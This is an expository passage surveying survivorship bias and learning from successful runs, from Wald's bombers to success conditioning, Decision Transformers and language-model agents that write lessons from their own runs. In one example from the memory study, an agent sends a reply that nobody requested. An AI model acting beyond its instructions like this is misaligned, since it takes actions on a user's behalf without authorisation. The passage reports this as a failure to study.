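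In another example, with 500 planes, Wald calculates a 95% confidence interval for q of 0.80 to 0.91. More planes would narrow that interval by reducing sampling error, but they would not test his assumption about where shots land.

### The missing denominator

In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) finds the same bias in what managers learn from other companies. Failed firms disappear, and books and the business press concentrate on successful ones. As a result, risky practices can look beneficial even if they make no difference on average. Suppose 1,000 cautious firms each earn a return of 5%. Of 1,000 risky firms, half earn 15% and half lose 5% and close. Both groups average 5%, but the surviving risky firms average 15%.

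A habit can also be common among successful firms because it is common everywhere. Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell gives his students the example that all successful executives brush their teeth. Another example came from a seminar where a speaker described serial entrepreneurs as persistent and able to win support for projects most people doubted. Denrell thought someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

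Finding out whether a habit helps requires dividing the successes with the habit by the attempts with it, and data on successes alone doesn't include the number of attempts. For example, if 100 of 1,000 firms succeed and 95 of those 100 have a certain habit, we still need to know how many of the 900 failed firms have it too.

| Share of failed firms with the habit | Success rate with the habit | Success rate without it |
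|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 1% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 36% |

The 95% is the same whether the habit is valuable, irrelevant or harmful. Studying another thousand successes would measure that figure more precisely but wouldn't show which row is right, whereas a sample of failures would. About 200 randomly chosen failed firms are enough to tell the last two rows apart with roughly a 5% chance of error. Language-model agents that write lessons from both their successes and their failures can make the same comparison.

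### What imitating the winners produces

Engineers often discard failed runs. To improve a language model, for example, they have it answer each question several times, keep the correct answers and train it on those. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this *success conditioning* and notes that the same idea appears in robotics, game playing and the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Before the paper, the practice was widely used without a clear account of what it optimises.

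Let π₀ be the policy that produced the runs. Let Q(s, a) be the probability that a run succeeds if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues with π₀. Let V(s) be the probability of success from s, averaged over the actions π₀ might take. Of all visits to s, a share π₀(a|s) × Q(s, a) lead to action a and then to success, and a share V(s) lead to success by any route. Dividing one by the other gives the policy that the successful runs display:

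π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × Q(s, a)/V(s).

With more successful runs, a learner gets closer to π₊. This differs from π₀ wherever some actions succeed more often than others.

Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions, A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and B, which succeeds 20% of the time. In 1,000 runs, it takes each action 500 times and succeeds 300 times with A and 100 times with B, so A accounts for 75% of the successful runs. Someone who saw only those runs would conclude that the agent strongly prefers A, and seeing more successful runs would only make them more confident in this wrong conclusion. An agent that chose A 75% of the time, in a task where both actions worked equally well, would produce the same 75/25 split among its successful runs.

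Wald's correction works here too. Dividing each action's count by its success rate gives 300/0.6 = 500 and 100/0.2 = 500, which restores the even split. But as with the bombers, the success rates can't be estimated from the successful runs alone.

The distortion helps if the goal is good performance. An agent that copies the 75/25 split succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, up from 0.4.

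### Why it cannot make things worse, and why it may barely help

Russo proves that π₊ is at least as likely to succeed as π₀ from any state. π₊ reweights each action's probability in proportion to its chance of success, so the average of Q goes from V to V + Var(Q)/V. A variance is never negative, so the average cannot fall. This holds in every state, so later choices in a run cannot undo the improvement.

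The size of the improvement depends on what Russo calls *action-influence*, which is the square of the standard deviation of Q divided by its mean. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the mean is 0.4, so the action-influence is 0.5² = 0.25. Russo proves that two other quantities always have the same value:

- The relative gain from choosing one action with π₊ and then returning to π₀. Here success rises from 40% to 50%, which is a relative gain of 25%.
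- The size of the change in policy, measured by the average of (π₊/π₀ − 1)² over the actions of π₀. Here A's probability rises by half and B's falls by half, so the average is again 0.25.

When actions have similar success rates, the mix of actions in successful runs is close to the mix in all runs. Russo gives an example with two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If a learner starts by choosing each action equally often, imitating the successful runs raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. More data does not help, because the true split between the two actions among successful runs is 49.5% to 50.5%. A learner that also counted failures could compare the two success rates and pick the better action after about 27,000 tries, with a 5% chance of error.

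Because the three quantities are equal, a developer can judge the likely gain without running the new policy. If the new policy barely differs from the old one on the successful runs, the gain will be small. Russo leaves open how well this check works in large-scale training.

Repeating the procedure helps when the actions differ enough. In the 60/20 example, each round triples the odds of A over B, so A's share rises to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. In Russo's example, the better action takes 110 rounds to reach 90%. Actions the agent never tries stay at zero, and rare actions gain slowly because no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/V in one round. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time, an action that always works but appears once in 1,000 choices rises to only one in 400.

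The guarantee applies to the exact π₊, which a learner can only estimate. In the 60/20 example, a learner that copies the split between A and B in just ten successes has about a 2% chance of seeing more B than A, and it will then do worse than the original agent.

Earlier researchers had been more critical, largely because they compared the learned policy with the best possible policy instead of the original one. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, describe an agent that usually makes the wrong choice. For example, it might take an action with a 90% success rate only 10% of the time, and otherwise take one with a 10% success rate. Successes with each action then make up 9% of all runs, so the successful runs are split evenly between the two. Imitating them raises the success rate from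 18% to 50%, still far below the 90% that the better action would achieve if it were always taken.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that imitating runs with a chosen total reward can find the best policy if the environment is deterministic, the target is the best achievable reward, and some recorded runs reach it. But those runs can be extremely rare. In their example, runs last H steps and begin with a choice between two moves. After the better move, one action earns 1 point per step, but the recorded agent takes it only 10% of the time. After the worse move, the agent earns half a point on half its steps. Any total that both routes can reach is more common on the worse route, so imitating runs with that total favours the worse move. Only totals above H/2 favour the better move, and at most one run in 10^(H/2) reaches one. For 20 steps, that is one in 10 billion. A method that learns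 the value of each step separately needs far less data because it can combine good steps from different runs.

### Luck that a copy cannot repeat

A run can succeed because of the agent's actions, favourable events in the environment, or both, and imitation can reproduce only the actions.

Suppose the hospital shortens its cart's run from four actions to three. The cart still goes ahead from the dock and meets a shut fire door once in 50 runs, but after that delay it is still in the hall when it takes its last action, so the run fails. The door is open in every successful run, so the route looks completely reliable no matter how many of these runs are collected. A copy that follows the route perfectly still fails 2% of the time.

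Russo measures this gap with M, the largest ratio, across states, of how often successful runs visit a state to how often runs that follow π₊ visit it. For the cart, M is about 1.02, because successful runs always reach the ward in time and the copy's runs do so 98% of the time. If every success depends on an event that happens a quarter of the time, M is at least 4.

This number determines how much a learner can lose by copying imperfectly. If its average log loss per successful run exceeds the lowest possible by Δ, its chance of success differs from that of π₊ by at most

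√(M × Δ/2).

When M is 1 and Δ is 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. In the 60/20 example, this bound is just tight enough to guarantee that the copy is no worse than the original agent. When M is 4, the bound doubles to 20 percentage points.

In text generation, the gap disappears. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the transition adds it to the end. Only the model's choices affect what happens next, so a model that follows π₊ produces the successful texts with the same frequencies as in the filtered data, and M is 1.

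This is true for each prompt separately. If a model answers half of its prompts correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, nine in ten of its correct answers are to the easier half, so a developer who pools all the correct answers will train mostly on easy prompts. Chance becomes a factor again when a model searches the web or negotiates with a person, because success then depends on responses the model doesn't control.

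### How a high threshold rewards gambling

Many tasks have a score instead of a clear success or failure, and developers keep the runs that score above some threshold. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions. One always scores 0.6. The other scores 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.9, only runs that used the second action are kept, so an agent that imitates them will always choose the action with the lower average score.

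| Runs to imitate | Share that gambled | Average reward after imitation |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 50% | 0.40 |
| Each run with a probability equal to its reward | 25% | 0.50 |
| Runs that scored above 0.5 | 17% | 0.53 |
| Runs that scored above 0.9 | 100% | 0.20 |

The second row treats a reward of 0.6 as a 60% chance of success. This preserves the original aim on average, so Russo's guarantee applies, and the numbers are the same as in the 60/20 example. A threshold changes the aim from a high average reward to a high chance of passing the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 helps, because the safe action always passes and the gamble rarely does, but at 0.9 the safe action never passes.

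By Russo's formula, the gain with a threshold divided by the gain in the second row equals the square root of the ratio of the two action-influences, multiplied by the correlation between how the two criteria rate the actions. A threshold of 0.9 raises the action-influence from 0.25 to 1, which doubles the size of the change. But the correlation is −1, so the agent loses 0.2 instead of gaining 0.1. In an example with 100 actions, Russo finds that moderately high thresholds work much better than the second row's method, while very high ones leave the agent worse than when it started.

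*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies the same problem in Decision Transformers, which are trained to predict an agent's next action from its situation and the total reward that followed. After training, a user asks the model for a high reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries three actions equally often. One always gives a reward of 1. A second gives 1 half the time and a large loss otherwise, averaging −2.5. One third of the runs with a reward of 1 used the second action, so a model asked for a reward of 1 chooses that action a third of the time and averages −0.17, even with unlimited data.

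They prove that this kind of imitation can reliably reproduce a result only if knowing the result reveals nothing more about how the environment responded. A payment of 1 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble succeeded. Their remedy, ESPER, groups runs so that a run's group does not help predict the environment's chance responses, then replaces each run's score with its group's average. If the groups correspond to actions, a lucky gamble gets the same score as the unlucky ones, −2.5. The method needs the failed runs to compute these averages.

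Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the agent wins by making a tile worth 128. The model trained on actual scores won at best 57% of the time, compared with 81% for ESPER and 70% for a method that estimates the value of each action. Increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps did not improve the model trained on actual scores, but it brought ESPER's results closer to its target scores.

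### When every run counts as a success

Some methods keep failed runs by treating whatever each run achieved as its goal. If a robot aims for one shelf and ends up at another, its run becomes a successful example of reaching the second shelf. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can make a policy worse, because it pools runs in which the robot was trying to do different things.

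Suppose the robot has two goals, X and Y, and always ends up at one of them. Action A leads to X 60% of the time, and action B leads to Y 60% of the time. When the robot aims for X it chooses A 90% of the time, and when it aims for Y it chooses B 90% of the time, so it reaches its goal in 58% of runs. If it aims for each goal equally often, half of all runs use A, but 60% of the runs that end at X do. A robot that copies the runs that ended at X when it wants to reach X succeeds only 52% of the time.

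This is consistent with Russo's guarantee, because imitation does improve on the pooled policy, which chooses A and B equally often and reaches X 50% of the time. But pooling had already reduced performance by more than imitation improved it. In an example by Eysenbach and colleagues, the net loss is about 13%. They also prove that repeated rounds can keep making a policy worse. More data or a larger network doesn't correct this, because the problem is in the distributions.

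Their correction compares how often an action appears in runs that reached a goal with how often it appears in the pooled data, and uses that ratio to adjust the robot's existing policy for the goal. In the example, A's share rises from 90% to 93% and the success rate from 58% to 58.6%. The median improvement was only 3% on a set of standard robot tasks, but it was 149% on versions with unevenly distributed actions and 62% on versions with unevenly distributed goals. With a single goal there is nothing to pool, and imitating successful runs improves the policy as Russo describes.

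### Right answers from wrong reasoning

When a language model writes text, the environment adds no randomness, but the model can still reach the right answer by accident through faulty reasoning. If developers check only the answer, they keep that reasoning and train the model on it.

A check of the final answer alone can reward a run that contains a mistake. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a study of training data for language models, gives an example about a girl who is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. A model calculated her progress as 60 − 90 = −30 pages, dropped the minus sign and correctly answered that she had four hours of reading left. In *ContextRL* (2026), a model looked at a picture of two magnets with their south poles facing each other, described them as attracting, and still chose the right option.

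Not every error in a correct run matters. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 correct runs that contained a reasoning error and finds that only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. In one of these, the model had to say whether putting a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. It answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but the correct reason is that the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency. The researchers selected these runs because they contained errors, so two in 24 is not the rate among all correct answers.

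Success conditioning removes faulty reasoning faster when that reasoning fails more often. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) analyzes a task where a model must work out whether certain digits in a string of zeros and ones add up to an odd or even number. If it uses a wrong digit at some step, it still gets the right answer half the time. Suppose a model uses the right digits in 10% of its runs. Those runs and half of the other 90% give correct answers, so only 18% of the correct answers come from sound reasoning. Each round of imitating the correct runs doubles the odds of sound reasoning, raising its share from 10% to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. But the share of a shortcut that gives the right answer to every training question never falls, even if the shortcut fails on other questions.

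Developers can also grade the reasoning. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model scores each mathematical solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric. Among solutions with a correct answer, 98.2% of those that scored 0 had flawed reasoning, compared with 17.6% of those that scored 10. Keeping only the solutions that scored 10 would therefore remove most of the flawed reasoning, but the model would still learn from bad arguments in more than one in six of the remaining examples.

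## Lessons that language-model agents write from their own runs

A language-model agent works on a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Engineers can improve it by training the model on its successful runs. They can also leave the model unchanged and have it write *lessons*, short principles that the agent reads at the start of later tasks. People can read and edit the lessons, but each one is a guess about why a run turned out as it did.

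Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, compared three well-known systems that write lessons:

| System | What it writes | Runs it used in the test | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) | step-by-step workflows | successes | all workflows |
| ExpeL | a list of rules, which it revises after each run | successes | all rules |
| ReasoningBank | reasoning strategies | successes and failures | strategies from similar tasks |

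Each system read the same runs once, each labeled as a success or a failure. ExpeL normally retries failed tasks and compares the failed attempts with a success at the same task. The test allowed no retries, so ExpeL learned only from successes.

### One label for many actions

In one run from the study, an agent had to put a kettle on a shelf in a simulated house. It started searching at the first cabinet and completed the task with its 20th action, putting the kettle on shelf 1. Someone writing a lesson from this run could recommend searching the cabinets first, searching in numerical order, or using the nearest shelf. The label "success" is consistent with all of these. There are 2^20, or about a million, possible answers just to the question of which of the 20 actions were necessary. The writer can rule out most of them with common sense, but also has to guess when the lesson applies.

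*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's successes alone do not show which of its steps were necessary. Failures leave similar uncertainty, since the cause could be any of the agent's actions or something it never did.

A lesson can leave out the answer even when the rest of the record contains it. In one kind of task, an agent has to look at an object under a lamp, and it must be holding the object to succeed. ExpeL wrote a rule that the task is complete once the lamp is on and the object is either beside it or in the agent's hand. In one of the runs behind the rule, the lamp was already on with a pencil next to it, but the task ended only four turns later, when the agent picked up the pencil. An agent that followed the rule turned on a lamp beside a vase, declared the task finished and failed. Without the rule, it had solved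 the same task in all three attempts.

### Failures that appear only with memory

Lee and colleagues looked for more cases like this in eight sets of tasks, which included household chores, science experiments, crafting in Minecraft, phone apps and customer service. Among tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory, they found 355 failed runs with memory. A judge model compared each failed run with a successful one to find where the two diverged and why. It traced 184 of the failures, or 52%, to a lesson the agent had followed.

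The researchers also included their own system, WikiTrace, which lets the agent look up the run behind each lesson, and Insights Only, a version with the same lessons but no access to the runs.

| Cause of the failure | AWM | ExpeL | ReasoningBank | Insights Only | WikiTrace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong lesson | 2 | 31 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 70 |
| Lesson for another kind of task | 11 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 41 |
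| Misused lesson | 13 | 11 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 45 |
| Better lesson available | 6 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 28 |
| No link to memory | 36 | 52 | 41 | 24 | 18 | 171 |
| All failures | 68 | 101 | 78 | 62 | 46 | 355 |

AWM produced very few wrong lessons, probably because a workflow that has already succeeded contains few claims that could be false. But its agents still used workflows on unsuitable tasks. A correct lesson can also do harm. In one case, a friend had texted a user to request that they place an order and ask for payment, and the user told an agent to do what the message said. The agent did both, then also replied to the message, following a ReasoningBank lesson about such replies. The run failed because nobody had asked for a reply. In another case, an agent read a correct lesson that a customer can change the items in an order only once, and concluded that it could change the address several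 times.

The judge relied on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused a failure. Some of the 355 runs would also have failed anyway. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding three times in a row, and it still fails one run in ten after that.

To measure this effect, the researchers ran the agent three more times without memory. It failed 9.7% of the new runs on tasks it had solved in at least two of the first three. The three older systems had similar or higher failure rates on these tasks. Their lessons therefore caused some failures but must also have prevented others, or the rates would have been clearly higher than in the rerun. The failure rate was 6.5% for Insights Only and 4.5% for WikiTrace.

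Memory helped more on tasks that the agent had mostly failed without it. On those tasks, the older systems raised the success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points more than a rerun did, Insights Only by 27 more and WikiTrace by 35 more. Across all tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, between 80.3 and 81.7 with the older systems, 87.0 with Insights Only and 90.2 with WikiTrace.

### Keeping the run behind the lesson

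WikiTrace writes at most three lessons from each run and never merges them. Each lesson describes when it applies and links to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed and to the full record. The agent starts with all the lessons. It is told to open the source run if a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails.

In one crafting task, for example, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. With WikiTrace, the agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. With Insights Only, it followed the wrong lesson and failed. Across all tasks, lessons that were wrong or meant for another kind of task caused 13 failures with WikiTrace and 26 with Insights Only.

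In the household, science and crafting tasks, the agent opened source runs in 22% of its runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. Reading them changed its plan 43% of the time, most often by correcting a lesson.

Access to the source runs may not explain the whole improvement. Even when the agent opened none of them, it scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than with Insights Only and reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. The instruction to check lessons may therefore have made it more selective.

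### Successes, failures or both

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, tested how the mix of successes and failures affects the lessons. They drew five pools of runs from one collection, with success rates of 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. GPT-5.4-mini wrote lessons from each pool, and three agents then used them on new tasks.

The best mix of successful and failed runs depended on the benchmark. Lessons for editing spreadsheets worked better when more of the runs were successes, and lessons for fixing software worked best when most were. For household tasks, pools with many failures did best, and the researchers suggest that failed attempts there reveal invalid actions and dead ends. Pools with no successes consistently did worst, which they attribute to failures showing an agent what to avoid but not what to do instead.

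In Lee and colleagues' crafting and science tasks, by contrast, lessons from failures alone worked better than lessons from successes alone, and using both worked best. Lessons from failures were also riskier. When the agent received the lessons without the source runs (Insights Only), they led it to fail 9.3% of runs on crafting tasks it could normally solve, and 9.4% on science tasks. Adding the source runs reduced these rates to 7.1% and 8.9%.

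The best mix can also depend on which model writes the lessons. In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two models write guides to working with spreadsheets, starting from a rough draft. With the larger model, learning from failures raised the average score by 6.8 points and learning from successes raised it by 17.0. With the smaller model, failures raised it by 15.2 points and successes by 5.7. The three studies give no general rule for the best share of successes, but they suggest that discarding either kind of run is risky, because a step that appears in every success may be just as common among the failures.

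### Pooling runs and comparing them

A lesson from a single run may reflect a coincidence. Trace2Skill therefore reads many runs before it changes its guide. In the spreadsheet experiments, it worked as follows:

1. An agent attempts 200 tasks.
2. The model reads each run separately and proposes an edit to the guide. For a failed run, it can open the files, compare the agent's output with the correct answer and test a possible fix. If it cannot explain the failure, it proposes nothing.
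3. The model merges the edits in groups, keeps those that recur and drops those that appear only once or twice.

In one experiment this produced 323 edits, many of which recommended the same few procedures, such as recalculating formulas after a change and reading back the results. The larger model solved 48% of new tasks with a guide written by people, 70% after Trace2Skill revised that guide, and 56% when it used ReasoningBank with the same runs.

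A useless habit can recur as often as a useful one, so recurrence doesn't show that a pattern is useful. Trace2Skill has a better check for failures, because it can test whether a fix works, but it has no similar check for successes. Testing a fix requires the correct answers, which contain much more information than a label of success or failure.

A different approach is to compare good runs with bad ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, developed a system that scores how well each run went, as well as whether it succeeded. The score is a loss, so lower is better:

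loss = (1 − success) + (1 − quality).

Each run gets a success score of 1 or 0 and a quality score that starts at 1 and falls if the run is unusually long, contains invalid or repeated actions, or goes wrong early. A clean success has a loss of 0 and a clean failure has a loss of 1. Suppose a successful 20-step run is the longest attempt at its task, with two invalid actions, two repeated ones and a first error at step 5. Its loss is 0.86, almost as high as a clean failure's. The system writes lessons by contrasting low-loss runs with high-loss ones. To estimate how much existing lessons help, it runs tasks with and without them and compares the losses.

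When the researchers replaced this loss with success or failure alone, the success rate on household tasks in familiar rooms fell from 91% to 79% with one of the two models they tested. It rose to 85% when the system stopped using its estimates to choose lessons, so using poor estimates was worse than using none. Even the full score assigns credit imperfectly, because an agent can receive several lessons at once, and the difference between runs with and without them reflects their combined effect.

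An agent can also choose runs that make the comparison easier. Chandra and colleagues let agents experiment in simulated physics puzzles. In a catapult puzzle, one agent found that changing an object's drop height by 0.25 moved its landing point by 1.5 to 2 units. A lesson based on such an experiment is better supported than one based on a single successful shot. In a transfer test, lessons from easier puzzles raised success on the catapult puzzle from 11% to 44%.

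### Showing a lesson only when it applies

Even a correct lesson can distract an agent that doesn't need it. For example, "broaden the search" is useful after several empty searches but not once the agent has found the right product. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a shopping agent with such lessons in view that found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it. When they removed the lessons about failures from an existing system called ACE, its average reward on shopping tasks rose from 0.335 to 0.391.

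The Sentry system hides lessons from earlier runs from the agent until it detects a problem, such as a loop or a claim that the agent's observations do not support. It then shows up to five lessons about that kind of problem. If it judges from the next ten steps that the agent has recovered, it stores a new lesson.

In a controlled test, the shopping agent earned a reward of 0.251 without stored lessons and 0.364 when Sentry showed them only after a matching failure. When the agent could also always see the full list, its reward fell to 0.296. Both cases used the same lessons, so the drop came from showing them when they did not apply.

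Sentry stores a lesson after the agent recovers, even if the agent would have recovered without its advice. In a test of 200 moments when Sentry intervened, each run was continued both with and without its help. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with help and 33.5% without. If help never prevented a recovery, about 55% of the recoveries with help would have happened anyway.

### When agents see only the survivors

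The systems discussed so far had access to failed runs, though some did not use them. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can correct for missing failures, in a game that resembles Wald's bomber problem. An agent designs a drone by deciding how well to protect each of seven parts, but sees damage only on drones that return.

In one group of scenarios, bad weather can break a drone's antenna, while a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. Most returning drones therefore have broken antennas. An agent that responds by strengthening the antennas makes the drones easier to find.

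The agent can discover this by experiment. Before it submits a design, it can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches and see how many survive. This lets it compare designs by their survival rates, which it can't learn from the damage on returning drones.

None of the 30 models did this reliably. The best one averaged 68% survival, compared with 52% for random designs and 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. When the researchers replaced the survivors' records with a balanced sample, survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5% for agents that could experiment and from 65.4% to 72.6% for models that received all their data at once. Being able to experiment therefore did not protect agents from the biased records. The researchers suspect that early biased observations led the agents to choose poor experiments. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger ones have appeared since.

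Some agents found good designs without understanding why they worked. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for explaining the causes. One agent reduced the antenna's protection to 5, within the optimal range, and saw 70% of its drones survive, but then submitted a design with a protection of 10. Agents that understood the causes also got more dependable results. Among agents whose designs had survival rates of 75% to 85% in the experiments, those that explained the causes correctly did 3 points better in the final test, while the others did 4.5 points worse.

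### Useful advice and accurate descriptions

A lesson can help agents succeed more often without accurately describing the agent whose runs it came from. An accurate description predicts what that agent would do, including in runs the writer has not seen.

How accurately a lesson describes an agent's behavior is separate from how useful it is as advice. For the hospital cart, "toss a coin at the shut door" describes the demonstrator exactly but doesn't improve on always waiting. "Take the lift from the basement" is good advice even if the demonstrator would stay there. Looking only at successful runs can also produce good advice that would be wrong as a description. In the earlier example, an agent chose equally often between two actions, but the better one appeared in 75% of its successful runs. "Choose that action" is good advice, even though the agent doesn't prefer it. Lessons from failures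 often recommend something the agent did not do, which is why they can help.

How much advice helps also depends on the agent that receives it. Huang and colleagues gave six agents the same spreadsheet lessons, which GPT-5.4-mini had written from the runs of a stronger model. The agents improved by between 1.8 and 9.5 points. How accurately the lessons describe the stronger model, by contrast, does not depend on which agent reads them.

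It is also hard to recognise good advice by reading it. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of lessons and asked which would help more. It was right 46% of the time, and only 16% of the time when the lessons differed by at least five points in their effect. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it was given criteria that favoured specific instructions, explanations of how failures happen and warnings about risky actions. But the researchers had derived these criteria from pairs with large differences and tested them on the same set of pairs. Better evidence for the criteria is that adding them to the instructions for writing lessons improved the results in all nine combinations they tried, by an average of 1.6 points.

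Testing directly whether a lesson helps means running an agent with and without it, which takes many runs. If a lesson raises success from 50% to 60%, telling it apart from one with no effect takes about 540 runs with the lesson and 540 without, for a 5% chance of error either way, by the same kind of calculation as for the cart's coin. In the main experiment by Huang and colleagues, lessons lowered the score in 25% of all combinations of writer, agent and benchmark, and in 47% of those for household tasks. But none of the household drops exceeded 3.5 points. Each household score appears to come from about 400 runs, and with that many independent runs, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two scores by about three points. Many of the lessons that seemed harmful may therefore have had no effect.

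## Repeating a task to find the decisions that matter

An agent that repeats a task will sometimes choose differently in the same situation. Comparing those runs shows whether the different choices led to different results, which a single run cannot show. *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) uses this comparison to score each decision, and uses the scores to choose which decisions an expert should correct. The expert is needed because some failures come from missing knowledge, which the agent cannot gain by retrying.

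### A score from eight runs

SynAct runs an agent eight times on each training task and groups the steps that different runs took from the same state. For each step in a group, it records the action and the run's end state, such as the final database query or the items the agent had crafted, and it doesn't need the correct answer to do so.

Suppose an agent has to report a shop's sales for March, and can select them by order date or payment date. The table gives the totals from eight runs for each of three shops. In shop A, customers always pay when they order, so the choice of date makes no difference. In shop B, the choice of date determines the total. In shop C, a later choice about refunds also affects the total.

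| Run | Date used | Total, shop A | Total, shop B | Total, shop C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | order | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 3 | order | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 4 | order | 900 | 900 | 870 |
| 5 | payment | 900 | 870 | 870 |
| 6 | payment | 900 | 870 | 870 |
| 7 | payment | 900 | 870 | 870 |
| 8 | payment | 900 | 870 | 900 |

The score is the *mutual information* between the action and the end state, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the end state. The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the end states, where p is the share of runs that finished in each. Entropy is 0 bits if all runs end the same way and 1 bit if they divide evenly between two end states. The score is then

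entropy of all the end states − average entropy among runs that took the same action.

For shop A this is 0 − 0 = 0 bits, and for shop B it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For shop C, the runs that used the same date split three to one, which has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so the score is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. A measure of how much the agent's actions vary would be the same for all three shops, because the agent used each date four times in each shop.

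### What the score can separate

SynAct ignores any action that fewer than two runs took. With eight runs, the most uneven split it can score is therefore six to two, which again has an entropy of 0.811 bits. If different actions never lead to the same end state, the score equals the entropy of the actions, so it is at least 0.811. If all the runs end in the same state, the score is 0. So any threshold between 0 and 0.811 separates these two kinds of decision without error.

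This guarantee applies to the recorded runs, which can be misleading by chance. Suppose that in each of eight runs an agent chooses between two actions, and an unrelated coin flip determines which of two end states it reaches. When both actions appear often enough to score, they still separate the end states perfectly one time in 128, and Liu and colleagues calculate an average score of 0.124 bits. With four possible end states, the average rises to 0.346 bits. If all eight runs end differently, every decision appears to separate the outcomes perfectly.

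SynAct therefore ranks decisions instead of applying a threshold. If the action chosen at a decision fully determines which of two end states follows, that decision ranks above an irrelevant one 99.5% of the time. If the end state matches the action only three times in four, as in shop C, the rate falls to 69%.

The two-run minimum also hides rare actions. The probability that at least two of n runs take an action of probability p is

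1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1).

With eight runs, SynAct has a 0.965 probability of keeping an action that the agent takes half the time, but only a 0.187 probability of keeping one that it takes a tenth of the time. For a 95% probability of keeping the rarer action, SynAct needs 46 runs, compared with 29 to see it at least once. If only half the runs reach the state where the agent makes the choice, it needs 93. So the method will often miss a correct action that the agent rarely tries.

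### When every run fails

A simpler score, based on success or failure instead of the end state, would give every decision 0 if all eight runs failed. The end states of failed runs can still differ. For example, if both totals for shop B are wrong because the agent forgot to exclude cancelled orders, the choice of date still scores 1 bit when scored by end state. In one set of crafting tasks, SynAct selected a decision from 49 tasks, 20 of which had no successful run.

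The score doesn't show which action is better, or whether either is right. In these experiments, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, stood in for a human expert. It received all the selected decisions at once, with success labels where they were informative, and wrote a rule of two to four lines and a description of the mistake the rule should prevent. At test time, the agent first tried each task without the rule. It tried again with the rule only if it had failed and its run showed that mistake, so the rule could not turn a success into a failure.

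Liu and colleagues tested four models with up to 32 billion parameters on database queries, crafting, shell commands and customer service. Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one round of corrections and 11.7 points at the best of ten rounds. The first figure is fairer, because the second comes from picking the best round after seeing the test results, and the agents' unaided accuracy varied by 3.4 to 8.5 points between rounds.

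The second attempt explains part of SynAct's advantage over other systems. When the agent made the same kind of second attempt using lessons from two rival systems, accuracy rose by 4.6 and 5.0 points, compared with 8.2 for SynAct in the same 12 settings. The gain also depends on the expert that writes the rule. When a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote it, the average gain on tasks where the agent used the rule fell from 8.8 to 4.9 points.

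How SynAct selects decisions seems to matter less. In an early test with eight settings, selection by end state raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.2 for random selection, 6.9 for selection by success and 6.8 for selection by how much the actions varied. Under the final procedure, all four methods raised accuracy by between 6.6 and 7.6 points across the 16 settings, too close to tell apart. When most mistakes are of one kind, an expert can find that kind in almost any sample of decisions.

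The choice of decision matters more when the expert corrects only one decision in one task, because no other examples can make up for a bad choice. In 138 customer-service cases across three models, correcting the highest-scoring decision rescued 24 cases, while correcting the decision where the agent's actions varied most rescued 14.

Evidence on the number of runs is limited. With a minimum of two runs per action, two actions require at least four runs, and in a test with the crafting tasks, two runs per task produced no rule. Four, eight and 16 runs led to gains of 20.7, 27.6 and 12.1 points, differences the researchers attribute to noise. They also report gains from two runs in another test, which is hard to reconcile with the two-run minimum per action.

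### Comparing successes with failures

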